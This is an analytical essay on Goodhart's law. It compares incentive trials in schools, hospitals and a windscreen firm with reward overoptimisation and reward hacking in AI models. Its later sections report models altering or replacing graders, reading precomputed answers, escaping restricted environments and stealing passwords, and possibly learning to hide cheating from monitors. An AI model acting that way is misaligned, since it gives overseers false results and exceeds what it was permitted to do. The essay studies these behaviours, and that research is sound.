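A randomised trial provides better evidence of the net effect, because chance decides which schools get the reward. Glewwe and colleagues studied a scheme that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The charity chose 50 of 100 struggling primary schools at random and offered their teachers prizes, such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. All teachers of grades 4 to 8 in a school won prizes if its pupils in those grades did well on the government's district exams or improved enough on their earlier results.

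The designers foresaw that teachers might keep weak pupils away from the exam. The formula therefore gave an absent pupil 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects, fewer than she could expect from guessing, and 0 in English. It also counted all the pupils enrolled at the start and no others, so a school gained nothing by recruiting clever pupils later.

By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula than the comparison schools. But about two thirds of this came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam, which one can see from the marks. A pupil who sat scored 38 on average, while an absent pupil counted for about 13. Attendance at the exam rose by 7 percentage points, and

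0.07 × (38 − 13) ≈ 1.8 marks

or about 0.14 standard deviations. Better performance by those who sat the exam contributed only about 0.08. The rule had stopped teachers from excluding weak pupils, but it had also given them an easier way to win than teaching. Sitting the exam cost about two dollars, a reason some families had not paid for it before. The dropout rate, which the designers had also hoped to reduce, did not change.

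The charity set its own exams, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year, pupils in the scheme did about 0.14 standard deviations better than others on the government exam and no better on the charity's. Most questions on the charity's exam that year required pupils to write an answer instead of choosing one. On its English paper, pupils in the scheme had a clear advantage on the harder multiple-choice questions and a smaller, uncertain one on the rest. Their headmasters reported more exam practice sessions. Teachers were absent about as often as before and set no more homework, although three quarters of those interviewed said they had set more.

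This is most likely an overstated gain, but Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the effects on the two exams could have arisen by chance. A modest improvement in real learning therefore remains possible. They found no sign of a reversal, since pupils did no worse on the unrewarded exam and teachers did not neglect the classroom activities that observers recorded.

Exam technique may still have helped the pupils, because exam results decide who goes to secondary school in Kenya. But places are limited, so a pupil who gets in by guessing well takes a place from someone else. A scheme can therefore help every child it covers without improving the country's education.

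### Bonuses for teachers in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a very different result from a larger trial in rural Andhra Pradesh. The researchers randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses for individual teachers, 100 to bonuses shared by the whole school, and 100 to no bonus. In the first year, a teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement beyond the first five in her pupils' average maths and language score. The researchers designed the average bonus to be about 3 per cent of a year's salary.

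After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also 0.11 ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for those subjects. If teachers had simply moved their effort from unrewarded subjects to rewarded ones, scores in science and social studies should have fallen.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also compared pupils' results on different kinds of question in the rewarded tests. Some questions closely followed the textbook's exercises, while others tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds, and the improvement did not differ significantly between them. They also did better on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test and on questions that were not multiple-choice. Drilling pupils on old papers would not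 produce that pattern. The extra learning in maths and language statistically accounted for the gains in science and social studies, perhaps because children who read better can also learn more from other textbooks.

In terms of the multitask model, effort on the rewarded subjects seems to have helped the unrewarded ones instead of displacing them. Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious about the Indian results. Some of the unrewarded questions were multiple choice, so practice at taking tests could have raised those scores too. They thought this would be easier to judge once the programme ended. Tests of school subjects also can't show whether teachers neglected curiosity or kindness.

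The bonuses also produced larger gains than two obvious alternatives. In the same project, 200 other schools received an extra teacher or a grant for materials. Their pupils gained about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the bonus schools, and the bonuses cost about a quarter less. Critics who want to abolish the bonuses therefore need to find a better use for the money than these two.

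### Why the two trials differed

Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that good results could be expected in India because a reward can add more effort than it misdirects when people do very little work to begin with. On any given day, about a quarter of India's primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. But low effort cannot explain why the results differed in Kenya, where about a fifth of teachers were absent and observers often found others drinking tea in the staff room during lessons. The bonuses did not raise teacher attendance in either trial. The Indian teachers appear to have taught more, or better, when they were at school.

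The Kenyan and Indian programmes also rewarded teachers differently. Kenyan teachers competed for a limited number of prizes, which depended on the results of the whole school. Most Indian teachers could earn a little more for each further improvement, and individual bonuses depended only on a teacher's own classes. By the second year, individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and shared ones by 0.15, though the statistical significance of the difference was borderline. Since shared bonuses also raised scores in India, sharing alone does not explain the Kenyan result.

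The Kenyan formula also offered a large, easy gain that had little to do with teaching. The Indian formula offered a smaller one, because a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and pupils in the bonus schools were no more likely to sit it than other pupils. This explanation is plausible, but the trials differed in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

Bonuses can also cost money without making results better or worse. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American trials of performance pay for teachers, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect on pupils' learning.

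### Paying teachers to turn up

Kerr mocked an insurer for "hoping for performance, while rewarding attendance". In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) tested what happens when an employer does this. They worked with Seva Mandir, a charity that runs small, single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan. At the start of the study, teachers were absent 44 per cent of the time.

The charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and a tamper-proof clock stamped the time on each picture. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers received a flat 1,000 rupees a month and the usual reminders to attend.

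Duflo and colleagues checked attendance separately from the photographs by sending staff to every school unannounced about once a month. These visits had no effect on pay. Over 30 months, the staff found teachers absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others, so teachers in the camera schools were coming to work more often and had not just learned to produce photographs.

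Once at school, these teachers were as likely to be teaching when a visitor walked in as their colleagues on flat pay. Children attended about as regularly as before when their school was open, but they received about 30 per cent more teaching because the schools opened more often. After a year, the children's test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than those of the other group. By February 2006, 26 per cent of them had moved up to government schools, compared with 16 per cent of the other group. The government schools required children to show that they were ready.

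Here, rewarding attendance also improved performance. This does not refute Kerr's example, because whether rewarding one behaviour also produces another depends on how hard it is to do the first without the second, and the two jobs differ in this respect. The school is shut when its only teacher stays away, so no teaching can happen without her. Once there, she had little to gain from sitting idle. The teachers told the researchers that they did hardly any preparation and followed a fixed routine, so teaching took little extra effort. An insurance clerk can be at her desk and still pay the wrong claim.

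Even a good measure works only if the employer enforces it. Duflo and colleagues describe a later experiment in which the government of Rajasthan used time stamps to monitor nurses, whose absence rate was about 44 per cent, and threatened to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Absence fell by about half in the first few months. The government then began to grant many exemptions. Although the monitoring continued, the nurses were soon absent as often as those outside the scheme.

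### Hospital waiting times

English hospitals faced much stronger pressure in the early 2000s. The government published star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. One target required emergency departments to deal with almost every patient within four hours.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, accepted that reported waits had improved greatly but gathered evidence of gaming. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside the emergency department, because waiting time was counted only from when they went in. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which reportedly caused at least 25 people to lose their sight.

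Two statistical studies looked for the same kind of harm across the country. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) found that waiting times fell dramatically under the four-hour target, with no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and co-authors, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt England's targets and sanctions. Waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, and the study found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely watched care or by sending patients home in worse health.

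These findings are consistent with the Bristol case. A hospital can seriously harm 25 people without changing any national average, and figures on deaths do not measure loss of sight. Patients seem to have benefited from the targets on average. They also wanted short waits, so the measure was closer to the goal than a test score is to an education. But the averages cannot show how many smaller groups of patients were worse off under the targets because nobody counted their follow-up appointments.

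### Windscreens

The best-known study from a private firm covers a job whose goal is unusually easy to measure. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed fitters at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved from hourly wages to payment per windscreen with a guaranteed minimum. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the increase came from the same workers fitting more windscreens, and the rest came from changes in who worked there, since piece rates attract and keep fast workers.

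Piece rates give a fitter a reason to rush and do poor work. But when a windscreen leaked or broke and the customer complained, Safelite knew who had fitted it and made him fix it in his own time. Poor work therefore cost him money, and Lazear found no fall in quality. The study was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, although Safelite introduced piece rates at different dates in different places, which makes a general improvement in business a less likely explanation for the result.

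Unlike the homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, Safelite could pay workers for speed without sacrificing quality, because those who did careless work bore the consequences. Few teachers or nurses work under such conditions.

### Why the usual evidence misleads

Famous cases make targets look worse than they are, because failures make better stories. Suppose 1,000 offices adopt a target, and it causes a reversal in 100 and a shared gain in 900. If someone writes about half of the reversals and one in a hundred of the gains, readers will read about 50 failures and nine successes. They will conclude that targets fail about 85 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Earlier research on teacher cheating had this problem, because it mostly investigated schools already under suspicion.

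Official figures, by contrast, understate gaming, because people hide it from whoever pays them. Even a method designed to find it misses most of the milder cases. Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering real answer sheets. It caught only 4 per cent of cases when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and fewer than 60 per cent when they corrected six answers for half the class. They also did not count teachers apparently filling in questions that pupils had left blank, a common practice that they thought many people would consider unethical. Their estimate of 4 to 5 per cent is therefore a minimum.

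Asking people does not solve the problem either, as the Kenyan teachers' claims about homework show. Scandals and official results cannot show how often targets do net harm, and only a few studies can.

### What separates good results from bad

| Reward | Rewarded measure | Second measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, classes suspected of cheating | Gain in reading twice the city average | Gain on the retest slightly below that average | Overstated gain |
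| Kenya, prizes for exam results | Formula up 0.22 standard deviations | No gain on a separate exam | Probably an overstated gain |
| Andhra Pradesh, bonuses for test scores | Maths up 0.27, language up 0.17 | Science up 0.11, social studies up 0.18 | Shared gain |
| Rajasthan, pay for attendance | Absence half that of other schools | Test scores up 0.17 | Shared gain |
| English hospitals, waiting times | Waits fell | No general decline found in other care | Shared gain on average, with reversals for some patients |
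| Safelite, piece rates | Output per worker up 44 per cent | No fall found in quality | Shared gain |

On this evidence, rewarding a measure does not usually do more harm than good. None of the trials or national comparisons found net harm on average. But these are mostly schemes that researchers helped to design or that kept good records, so they are probably better than the typical scheme.

The clearest difference is how easily people could raise the measure without serving the goal. In Kenya they could get more children to sit an exam, and in Chicago they could change students' answers. In Rajasthan a teacher could hardly produce two photographs of herself with eight children, taken five hours apart, without going to school.

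It also matters who produces the figures. In Andhra Pradesh, outside teams of five gave the tests, checked each child's identity and marked the papers centrally the same day. Two cases of cheating still came to light in the second year. In Chicago, school staff handled the answer sheets before sending them in, and were supposed to tidy up stray marks. Classes whose own teacher gave the test were about 50 per cent more likely to show signs of cheating. Cheating was about 65 per cent less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have had to tamper with two different tests. Jacob and Levitt thought that proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at a fairly low cost.

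Rewards seem to do more harm when they depend on a threshold. A Chicago school escaped probation by getting enough pupils above a single cutoff score, and teachers cheated most for pupils who had been somewhat below the national average, for whom a few extra marks could matter. The Indian bonus instead rose steadily with the class's average, so any child's progress could raise the teacher's pay. The designers also set each year's starting point at the higher of the last two scores, so that a school could not let its results slip to show a larger improvement later.

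These differences fit the theory well, but nobody has varied them one at a time. The Indian bonuses combined outside examiners, a steady scale and individual rewards, and any of these might have been unnecessary.

### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would randomly assign schools to rewards of several sizes, including none, and keep everything else the same. If the economists are right, the goal should improve more slowly than the measure, and rewards above a certain size should do more harm than good. Existing trials mostly compare one reward with none, so they cannot show what that size is. Randomly assigning the scoring to either outside examiners or the school's own staff would also show how much of the harm comes from letting staff score their own school's results.

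Every school would also need an unrewarded test in a different format, given by outsiders to all pupils, including those who missed the main exam. The researchers should repeat this test a year or two after the rewards stop. In Kenya the gain on the reward formula disappeared once the prizes ended, but the later test data were too incomplete to show whether pupils had kept what they learned. Because the patients in Bristol suffered from something nobody was counting, the researchers should also decide in advance which neglected goals to measure.

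The trial would have to be large. In Kenya, the estimated effects on the two exams differed by about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, a trial would need roughly 300 schools, about three times as many as in Kenya, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. It would need several hundred more to compare four sizes of reward as precisely.

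## Does a proxy fail in the same way when a machine optimises it?

A trial with several sizes of reward would need hundreds of schools, but AI researchers can run a similar experiment on a computer. They have the proxy written down in full, can optimise it as strongly as they like, and can restart training from the same point. AI training is therefore a good test of the second disputed question, whether a proxy fails only when people with their own interests respond to it.

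### How a reward trains a model

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the proxy. Developers can sometimes write the scoring program directly, for example one that runs tests on the model's code. No simple program can recognise a helpful reply, so developers score helpfulness with a reward model, which they train on people's choices between pairs of answers.

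A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without changing the model. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, much as an employer hires the best of 1,000 applicants. Neither method requires the model to have information about how the score works.

### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the goal as this pressure grows. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead, and treated its "gold" score as the goal. They had this model judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the judgements to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies.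 They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which had no influence on the optimisation.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

where *π*₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* under the starting model and *π*(*y*) is its probability after optimisation. The distance *d* is the square root of this. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

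best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *α* reflects how fast the gold score rises at first and *β* how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

For best-of-*n*, KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so one can calculate how many answers are too many. Suppose, using invented values, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25.

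| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks when the developer chooses from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from ten, but still much better than taking the first answer. The developer would have to choose from about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Over-optimisation can therefore reduce the gain without eliminating it. On the best-of-*n* curve the gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak, and on the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times that distance.

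Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

No one in this experiment had anything to gain. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so they did not expect adversarial failure in their results. They attribute part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores to regressional error. But independent, normally distributed errors could not have made the gold score fall, and they expect that the fall was mainly extremal. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model keeps rewarding length even when answers are already far too long. They did not test this interpretation separately.

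The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, because the gold model's score was the goal by definition. A real reward model learns from people, who may choose answers that only look good, so over-optimisation against their judgements could be worse than these curves suggest.

### What later work changed

Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their own experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but no neat formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose that the gain in the goal is roughly proportional to

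√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two sets the limit. If the developer has few comparisons, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Extra data also pays off slowly. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

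The formula fitted their results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent, and it held for both best-of-*n* and another optimisation method. It matches the early part of Gao's curves, where the gain grows with the square root of KL.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models resist over-optimisation better, but later evidence is less favourable. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs that each contained a good answer and one designed to fool the model. The models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick. The two results are compatible, because Gao and colleagues varied size and kept the training data the same, while the public models came from different developers and differed in many other ways. Size probably helps, but a developer can't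 assume that a larger model will be harder to fool.

### Programmed rewards

A reward model makes mistakes because it has learned from limited data. Tests for computer code can also be unreliable. They look safer because the code either passes or fails, but a program that can run code can sometimes change the tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw this happen when it tested OpenAI's model o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). For one task, o3 had to write a fast version of a calculation. Its code instead searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the part of the system that would have timed it properly. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always gave full marks.

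METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. The model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but that might not be the only cause of the higher rate, because the tasks may also have been harder. Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task, where the model still planned to cheat in most of its attempts.

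METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. This comparison is unusual because people and machines faced the same measure. It suggests that something other than the measure, perhaps conscience or fear of being caught, held the people back. But people could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw this.

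o3 does not learn from its score on a METR test, so the score is not a reward in the strict sense. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat on similar tasks in training, where cheating did raise its reward, and continued to do so in METR's tests.

### When the test is the casualty

Reward hacking also damages the figures people use to judge how capable AI systems are. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model tested with the same software. The result depended mostly on what to do with the runs in which it had cheated:

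| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The first method is METR's usual one, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. The last method clearly overstates it. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The police in Campbell's account had made the crime figures unreliable in much the same way.

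*Benchmarks* are fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare models. They are also targets, because companies publish a model's scores when they release it. Goodhart's law may not fully explain why a benchmark loses its value, since OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 found several different faults.

Some of the tests were wrong. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these, most often tests that required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. That is about 82 problems, so a model working honestly from the descriptions could hardly score above 84 per cent. These faults were there from the start rather than caused by pressure, and they made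 the models look worse than they were.

The other fault was leakage. The problems come from public software projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI prompted three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording for at least some problems. Leakage raises a score without improving skill, but it can happen even if nobody is trying to raise the score.

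OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

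There was also some reward hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. None of this amounts to over-optimisation, which would mean that scores kept rising after the models had stopped getting better at programming. The audits did not measure that, and they give no reason to think it happened.

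### Does hacking a reward require intent?

Gaming a measure does not require intent. Gao's models gamed their proxies without having any information about them. It is harder to tell whether o3 acted with intent. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast calculation fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This shows that o3 could recognise the plan as cheating, at least when asked, but not that any such recognition played a part when it produced the plan.

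A better test is to change what the model believes about the scoring and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles. The first copy's articles implied that graders reward one style of code and that the company's leaders prefer another, while the second copy's articles implied the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero.

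They applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In the late version, whether the model kept a promise also depended much more on what it had learned graders reward. These models had come to behave roughly as Kerr assumed people do.

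Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model might skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit that training happened to reinforce, without considering a grader at all. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score highly. The two tend to occur together, though. Another model that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards had a grader gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original.

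In November 2025, Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack rewards. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model then did much worse things than it had needed to do in training. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But when no grader was in view and misconduct could not earn a high score, the model seemed well behaved, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

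The researchers had picked the environments because they were hackable, so the result shows what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent hacking. An earlier experiment, in 2024, had a similar weakness. It trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and some went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though in fewer than one per cent of cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that models can clearly do such things, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would under natural conditions. METR's findings partly answer this for simple cheating, because METR had not set out to produce it.

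A proxy can fail without anyone's interests being involved, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The newer cases are closer to the adversarial kind, because the models seem to act on what they have learned about the scoring. It may not matter here whether a reward-seeking system really wants anything. In practice, an error in the proxy will probably do more damage if the system searches for it than if training can only find it by chance.

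### Do more capable systems exploit proxies more?

Some exploits take skill. On coding tasks in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward 8 per cent of the time, while three models with 7 or 8 billion did so 45 to 50 per cent of the time. METR also had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models.

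Other results suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well a model's code does on tests the model can see with how well it does on hidden ones. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but every model had one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked the reward less, but the largest still did so 11.9 per cent of the time when trained on clean data with the better of two rewards.

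These studies do not all measure the same thing. A weak model's code may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it is bad code, so the gap between the two scores in *SpecBench* would shrink as models became more skilled, even if deliberate exploitation did not decrease. Greater skill lets a model find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, but it also lets the model do the task properly, which makes the loopholes less useful.

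The effort needed to exploit a loophole also affects how often it is used. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in files that ranged from easy to find to encrypted and deeply buried. Models cheated less as the files became harder to reach, and two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. In schools, too, rewards did the most harm where people could raise the measure with little effort.

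Comparisons between companies suggest that training may matter more than capability in how often a model cheats. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent chance of cheating, against 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In 25 scenarios whose results the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, the rates of reward hacking were 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The same was true within one company in 2025, when *Quickly assessing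 reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that Anthropic's Opus 4 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7.

OpenAI thus went from the highest cheating rate that METR had detected in June to the lowest in Gray Swan's test in December. The tests are different, so this may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's models may also have learned to cheat in ways that monitors miss. METR had warned in 2025 that this could happen if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The detected rate is itself a proxy for actual cheating, and developers now have a strong reason to lower it.

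### An experiment that could decide

An experiment would give a clearer answer if it trained one family of models, in several sizes and with the same safety training, on the same coding tasks. The experimenters would plant a loophole in each task, and vary both how hard it was to reach and how much reinforcement learning the models received. Because they would know where every loophole was, they could check the computer's records to see whether a model had used it, without trusting a monitor. Hidden tests that never affected the reward would measure how well the models achieved the goal.

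If capability increases exploitation, larger models should use more of the difficult loopholes, and their scores on the hidden tests should peak earlier in training. If capability makes exploitation unnecessary, larger models should ignore even the easy loopholes in tasks they can do honestly. The experimenters could also measure the grader gap at each stage. Any exploitation while the gap is still near zero would result from selection alone, as in Gao's experiment. If exploitation appeared only as the gap grew, Kerr's and Campbell's accounts of interested agents would describe these machines better than the statistical account does.

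## Better measures, weaker rewards or human judgement?

A programmer who finds a loophole in a scoring program can close it and retrain the model, but a hospital cannot make its staff forget the old target. Its managers can look for a measure that is harder to game, attach less money to the current one, or ask someone who knows the work to judge it. The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from writers who distrusted measurement and thought that institutions had let it replace too much human judgement.

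### From the money supply to examination marks

Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that a government uses for control. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He thought this was an inevitable result of accountability, which he distinguished from responsibility, a steward's duty to look after what an owner has entrusted to him. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, took the law from Hoskin and gave it the wording most people now know. In the 2023 version of his paper, Manheim credits Hoskin with the paraphrase instead.

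McIntyre calls Strathern's version more succinct and more general than the original, but it is also about a different problem. In her next sentence, Strathern says that the more people expect a 2.1, the upper second-class degree that most British students hope for, the less it helps to tell one student from another. If half of all students get a 2.1 or better, the grade places a student in the top half, but if nine in ten do, it shows only that the student is not in the bottom tenth.

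Examiners may have become more lenient, or students may have learned more. If students learned more, the university got what it wanted from the target, but grades now rank people less well. A measure can therefore stop being good for one purpose because the target succeeded.

Strathern traces the habit of setting such targets to Cambridge. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her account of a 1792 proposal that examiners give every answer a numerical mark, so that they could declare the best candidate "Number One". Once people could measure how well students performed, they could also set a level that students ought to reach.

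Strathern writes mainly about what happened when the government began to examine the universities themselves. Teaching inspectors looked at each department's procedures for teaching and examining, but did not test what students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise rated research, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture". She compares this to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils to the exam. Such an audit can reward a university for having the right documents while revealing little about its students.

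Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, adds that nobody has to be deceived. Academics and auditors both know that the audit tests how easily others can audit a department, but they go on with it because money depends on the result. Much of what makes a department work, such as experience and the help colleagues give each other, never appears in its records. She also cites an example from Haridimos Tsoukas, a scholar of organisations. From 1993, British local councils had to publish 152 indicators, including the number of home helps who brought meals to elderly people. Some of those people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but a council could improve its figure only by sending more home helps.

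Strathern quotes the accountant Michael Power, who described a regress in which a public that doesn't trust the people who do the work has to trust inspectors, and then somebody has to inspect the inspectors. She compares this with public gift-giving in Mount Hagen, Papua New Guinea, where men who had promised wealth to another clan displayed themselves and handed it over before a crowd. The crowd judged them by whether they had kept their word, and its verdict emerged over months. People then put the wealth and decorations away, sometimes for years, because they thought that wealth grew only out of sight. The men had to account for themselves, but nobody inspected them continuously. Research whose value takes decades to become clear may need similar periods without inspection.

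This is a strong argument against auditing paperwork, but a weaker one for relying on judgement. In the Research Assessment Exercise, panels of academics in each discipline already judged the publications. Once money depended on the panels' opinions, universities still treated them as a target and adapted their policies to the exercise. A magazine for university managers reported this with approval.

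### Numbers that inform and numbers that pay

The historian Jerry Muller has made the best-known case for limiting what depends on numbers. In *The Tyranny of Metrics*, he argues that paying for measured performance does not work, but that metrics can be useful alongside judgement based on experience. He grants in an earlier essay, *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), that standardised data often beat an expert's intuition. A doctor who meets a rare disease is wise to rely on criteria drawn from many cases, and checklists have made flying and nuclear power safer.

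He objects to replacing judgement with measurement and then attaching rewards to the measurements. He blames this partly on managers who move between industries and do not know the work they supervise. One of his examples comes from Ed Burns, a former Baltimore detective who wanted to spend years building a case against leading drug dealers. His superiors preferred to arrest five teenagers a day on street corners, because every arrest counted the same.

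Austin called the alternative informational measurement. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of a police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars. The officers want accurate figures, since bad ones would send them to the wrong streets. They stop wanting accuracy once promotions depend on the same reports, as in Campbell's police cases.

Muller's best evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, some American programmes began publishing surgeons' success rates for bypass operations, and some surgeons then turned away the sickest patients. The usual measure counted an operation as a success if the patient was alive 30 days later, so hospitals kept some patients with little hope on life support for at least 31 days. A review that Muller quotes found little evidence that publishing results improved care more than measurement alone did, and concluded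 that surgeons did avoid high-risk patients. It could not determine whether the net effect was good or bad.

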